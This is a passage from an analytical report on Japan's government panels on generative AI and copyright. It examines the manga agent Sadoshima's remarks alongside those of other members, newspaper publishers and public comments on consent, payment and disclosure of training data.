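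Perhaps too few people had read the guidance. But some critics probably understood the law and objected anyway, and a list of lawful uses will not satisfy them. Public concern had not faded by November 2025, when the government received 352 comments in one week on the outline of its guideline for the proper use of AI. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that the comments dealt mainly with false information and the protection of intellectual property.

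### Two forecasts

In May 2024 Sadoshima said professional use was some way off, but it was already happening for backgrounds. The improvement that Takahiro Ozawa of the manga team Ume described in his 2025 column dates from about then. Sadoshima's account of June 2025 was much less favourable, but he was speaking of the fine detail in manga and anime as a whole, including faces, where small errors matter more to readers than they do in backgrounds.

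By April 2026 the lawyer Atsushi Okada was calling generative AI an indispensable tool for creators. He was arguing for licensing and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence of how many professionals used it. The forecast looks too cautious for backgrounds, but for work that has to meet a professional standard throughout, it looks about right up to mid-2025.

His other forecast was that foreign developers would train on Japanese work and that Japanese creators would end up using their tools. He said in 2025 that the first part was happening, and Tanaka told the panel in September that generative AI was causing more copyright infringement. Neither man's recorded remarks name a model or a character it had reproduced. The remarks show that two well-placed people saw a growing problem, but they are not a substitute for testing what the models produce.

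The second half remains unproven. In June 2025 Sadoshima still described a market takeover by foreign tools as a possibility, and in April 2026 he spoke about Japanese creators losing revenue to foreign platforms, which can happen whatever software they draw with. Japan had also begun to build alternatives. In November 2025 the economy ministry told the panel that it was supporting start-ups that develop models for fields where Japan is strong, such as anime, and helping a community form around them. This is close to what Sadoshima asked for in August 2023.

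## How his remarks compare with those of other members and of creators' groups

Creators wanted different things from the government. Some used AI and wanted to publish without facing accusations. Others wanted developers to ask permission before training on their work, pay for it, or at least disclose what they had used. The minutes of the council's first six meetings and its ninth do not record Sadoshima asking for consent, payment or disclosure. His remarks at those meetings mainly served creators who used AI or might start using it.

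### Okada and Tanaka

If the speaking order identifies them correctly, Okada and Tanaka paid more attention than Sadoshima did to the people whose work AI draws on. On 26 May 2023 Okada, like Sadoshima, found copyright law broadly sound, but thought a way of paying content owners was worth debating. On 26 June a speaker who was probably Tanaka objected to AI users who taunt the artists who made the original pictures. He also warned against discouraging people from using AI.

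Sadoshima had just described the same quarrels from the other side, as attacks on people who did well with AI. Neither man said how common the behavior he described was, but if taunting was common, some artists had a grievance that knowing the law better would not resolve.

Both men wanted to educate the public. On 22 May 2024 a member, again probably Tanaka, asked for people to learn that AI output resembling an existing work can infringe copyright, which would help protect artists whose work is copied. Sadoshima had been more worried about artists being falsely accused. Public education could easily cover both points.

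### Sadoshima at the IP Study Group

In October 2023 the government convened the IP Study Group (AI時代の知的財産権検討会), under Toshiya Watanabe, to consider generative AI and intellectual property. The Agency for Cultural Affairs was already working on copyright, so the group spent much of its time on other rights, technical measures and ways of paying creators. Ema and Okada sat on it with Sadoshima. Its minutes are transcripts that name each speaker, so they show his views in 2023 far better than the council's minutes do.

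According to the minutes of the first meeting, on 4 October, Sadoshima said that people who argued about infringement seemed to imagine someone typing a prompt and getting a finished illustration. He expected such pictures to lose their commercial value as AI spread, until they were much like today's fan art. The creators he worked with or visited, he said, used AI differently. A person made something, a model polished it, the person corrected the result and gave it to a different model, and so on.

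His example was a weekly manga serial at Cork. He said AI might make it possible to reach in a week a standard of work that used to take about a month, which is too slow for a weekly. It had not cut the work to a single day. He concluded that people were wrong to assume that work made with AI involved little creativity. Because he said "might" and named neither the manga nor the software, his example is evidence of a trial, not of a finished result.

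He also described teenagers who used all sorts of digital tools every day, suddenly faced accusations of infringement and withdrew everything they had published. He thought they and his generation had quite different ideas of what was normal. He wanted rules for new creators who use AI, as well as an answer to the question of training AI on existing creators' work. That day, no other member mentioned people in the teenagers' position.

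Other members raised the three demands that Sadoshima left out. Okada said that even a precise interpretation of copyright law would achieve little unless AI companies were reasonably transparent. Masaaki Fukuda, an AI developer who had worked on generative AI since 2017, went further on consent than Sadoshima, the creators' agent. He suggested that some institution keep track of works whose creators did not consent to training. The lawyer Kensaku Fukui supported payment and cited the picture agency Shutterstock, which had begun sharing revenue from AI training with its contributors that February.

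Ema said that individual artists who suspected a model had used their work could complain on social media but had no idea what to do next. She proposed that developers provide a contact point and follow guidelines on what to explain when somebody asks.

Sadoshima said less at the group after that autumn. The minutes of the fourth meeting, in December 2023, contain no remarks by him. At the fifth, in January 2024, the chair invited him to speak and he replied that he had nothing in particular to add, according to the minutes. He was due to leave the two-hour meeting of 21 March 2024 after an hour. He was absent from the second meeting and from the eighth, in October 2025. At the second, the group heard from JASRAC, the music society he later held up as a model.

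### How the named statements affect the attributions

Sadoshima's statements to the group support most of the council remarks that the speaking order assigns to him.

| Remark in the council | Statement under his own name | Effect on the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023: AI cuts creators' hours | 4 October 2023: AI allows better work on the same schedule | Supports it, with a change of emphasis |
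| 26 May 2023: AI may change what people mean by creativity | 4 October 2023: AI will force people to ask again what creativity is | Strong support |
| 26 June 2023: people who use AI face accusations | 4 October 2023: young creators withdraw work after accusations | Strong support |
| 8 September 2023: people fear a public attack if they use AI | 4 October 2023: as above | Some support |
| 7 November 2023: foreign companies may train freely on manga | 7 November 2023: nobody can stop small developers from training | Support |
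| 22 May 2024: professionals will not use AI for some time | 4 October 2023: Cork is trying AI on a weekly serial | Some doubt |

The September attribution is still weak. Sadoshima clearly had the same worry less than four weeks later, but others could have shared it.

The May 2024 remark is harder to reconcile with the transcript. The speaker said AI had hardly appeared in creative work, although Sadoshima had described his own company's trials seven months earlier. Sadoshima may have considered those trials exceptional, but the discrepancy makes the already doubtful attribution to him less certain.

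### The newspapers' demands, and his reply

The group heard from the Japan Newspaper Association on 7 November 2023, the same day Sadoshima told the council about Chinese manga software. According to the minutes published by 首相官邸, the Prime Minister's Office, the newspapers wanted AI companies to buy their articles. Fukuyama of the *Asahi Shimbun* said that publishers already sold collections of text, so developers should buy them in the usual way.

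He particularly disliked the suggestion that publishers were at fault if they had not used robots.txt, a file websites use to ask automated programs not to collect their pages. He thought the fault lay with whoever took the articles. He added that his newspaper had changed its terms of use that June to forbid such collection, but he was unsure how much legal force the terms had.

The newspapers' evidence was weaker than their argument. One of their examples was an answer from Microsoft's Bing that closely matched a newspaper article. Fukui suggested that Bing had found the article through a web search and summarized it, in which case the match would not be evidence about training. The newspapers' representatives accepted this. Fukuyama maintained that taking articles for training without payment was a separate wrong.

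Sadoshima told them that their demands were reasonable as things stood. He said that Cork, which produced manga and novels, would also be in trouble if AI models learned from its works and people made similar ones without permission. But he wanted rules that would still work in five or ten years. He expected that by then individuals would be adapting models themselves and offering large numbers of AI services. An association could negotiate with Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, but he did not see how it could apply the same terms to all those individuals.

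This is his clearest statement from 2023 on consent and payment, and it corrects the impression given by the council's minutes. He had thought about both and had no objection in principle, but he doubted that anyone could enforce them for long.

Fukuyama called this perceptive. He said thousands or tens of thousands of small developers were reportedly already building services on models rented from large companies. The newspapers would pursue misuse wherever they found it, but he thought the first priority was to regulate the source, by law or something close to it.

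### What others asked for

The group's public consultation that autumn drew more than 1,100 comments, which officials summarized at the December meeting. Some people wanted developers to get permission before any training, and others thought the existing law needed no change. A few comments resembled Sadoshima's remarks. One person asked the government to state plainly that abuse was unacceptable, and another asked it to listen to young people.

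Even people who wanted more protection disagreed about payment. Some wanted to set their own price and receive a continuing income. Others did not want to sell at all, and one wrote that their drawings were not something to turn into money. Another objection was that a model may be trained on billions of images, so paying even one yen for each would cost billions of yen but bring each artist almost nothing.

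The Agency for Cultural Affairs received about 25,000 comments on its draft approach to copyright in early 2024, 73 of them from companies and other organisations. The head of its copyright division summarised the main points at the March meeting. Rights holders argued that large numbers of pictures in one creator's style could replace that creator, so Article 30-4 should not cover the training used to produce them. Creators wanted the agency to say that training on known pirate copies infringes copyright. Some comments also called for developers to record what their models were trained on and eventually disclose it, and for the government to encourage payment.

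The agency met only some of the rights holders' demands. It kept to the principle that copyright does not protect style, but warned that people cannot excuse copying a work's creative expression by calling it style. It did not treat training on known pirate copies as infringement in itself, but said a company that did this might be responsible if infringing output followed. It also promised to bring rights holders and developers together, because it had found that they knew different things and had little trust in each other.

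These comments show that consent, payment and disclosure were common demands by the time Sadoshima was asking the council for guidance and reassurance. They came from people who chose to write, so they don't measure how many creators held each view.

### The case for his approach

Artists who use AI need protection too. The teenagers Sadoshima described may not have broken any law, and a rule requiring consent for training would not have helped them. It might have made things worse by giving their accusers another reason to call the work illegitimate.

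Creators also disagreed about training itself. Akihiro Hino, who runs the game company Level-5 and writes and directs many of its games, told the group that his staff collected ideas from people and from AI, chose the best and had people draw the final version. For the fifteenth anniversary of Level-5's *Inazuma Eleven* series, they chose a layout that AI had proposed. He opposed restrictions on training, partly because he thought somebody would ignore them and end up with the strongest model. Hino's company owns its characters and can afford lawyers, so he does not represent freelance illustrators, but much of his own work was at stake.

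Fukuyama himself said that no improvement in Japanese copyright law would bind Microsoft or Google, and he wanted Japan to consider rules that would apply to companies abroad. Without such rules, a consent requirement might fall mostly on Japanese developers. Okada also worried that strict demands could put companies just starting at a disadvantage to those that had already trained on everything they wanted.

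Consent is also difficult to withdraw. Okazaki, a specialist in the technology, explained at the same meeting that removing a work from a trained model means retraining the model without it. A developer might do this every few months, but not each time an artist complained.

### The case against it

Sadoshima's argument about small developers is weaker than he suggested, because an association that can't negotiate with ten thousand individuals can still negotiate with OpenAI. Many of those individuals depend on a large company's model, so an agreement with that company would cover much of the training behind their services.

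It would not cover an individual who further trains an existing model on one artist's pictures. The artist has most to lose in such cases, because the result may compete directly with her, and the agency later thought that these were the cases where a developer was most likely to need permission. Sadoshima was right that they would be hard to police, but that is a reason to look for better enforcement and only a weak reason to drop the demand.

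He also offered little to artists who did not want AI to learn from their work. The law scholar Tamura at least suggested that if an artist blocks collection by a recognised technical method and a developer gets round it, Article 30-4 should no longer protect the developer. Tamura preferred this to a compulsory payment scheme, which he thought would cost a lot to run and might distribute the money badly. But his remedy suits newspapers better than illustrators, because a website's owner controls its robots.txt file and most illustrators post on sites they don't own.

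The guidance he asked for could reassure artists who already used AI lawfully, but it would not give artists the right to refuse the use of their work for training.

Creators also had some reason to hope for payment. Fukui told the group in March 2024 that OpenAI had reportedly offered news publishers between one and five million dollars a year, though he knew of few completed deals and it was often unclear what the money would buy. Manga artists have much less bargaining power than newspapers, which is a reason for them to negotiate together, possibly through agencies such as Cork.

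Sadoshima moved in that direction. The licensing platform he proposed in September 2025 would partly address the question he had put to the newspapers, since a small developer could pay one body instead of approaching thousands of artists, but it would still depend on developers coming forward. At the same time, he asked for openness about training data, which the IP Study Group was working on by the following spring. At its meeting on 21 April 2026, the members had before them a draft "Principle Code" and a set of examples of what to disclose in outline (AI時代の知的財産権検討会, 2026).
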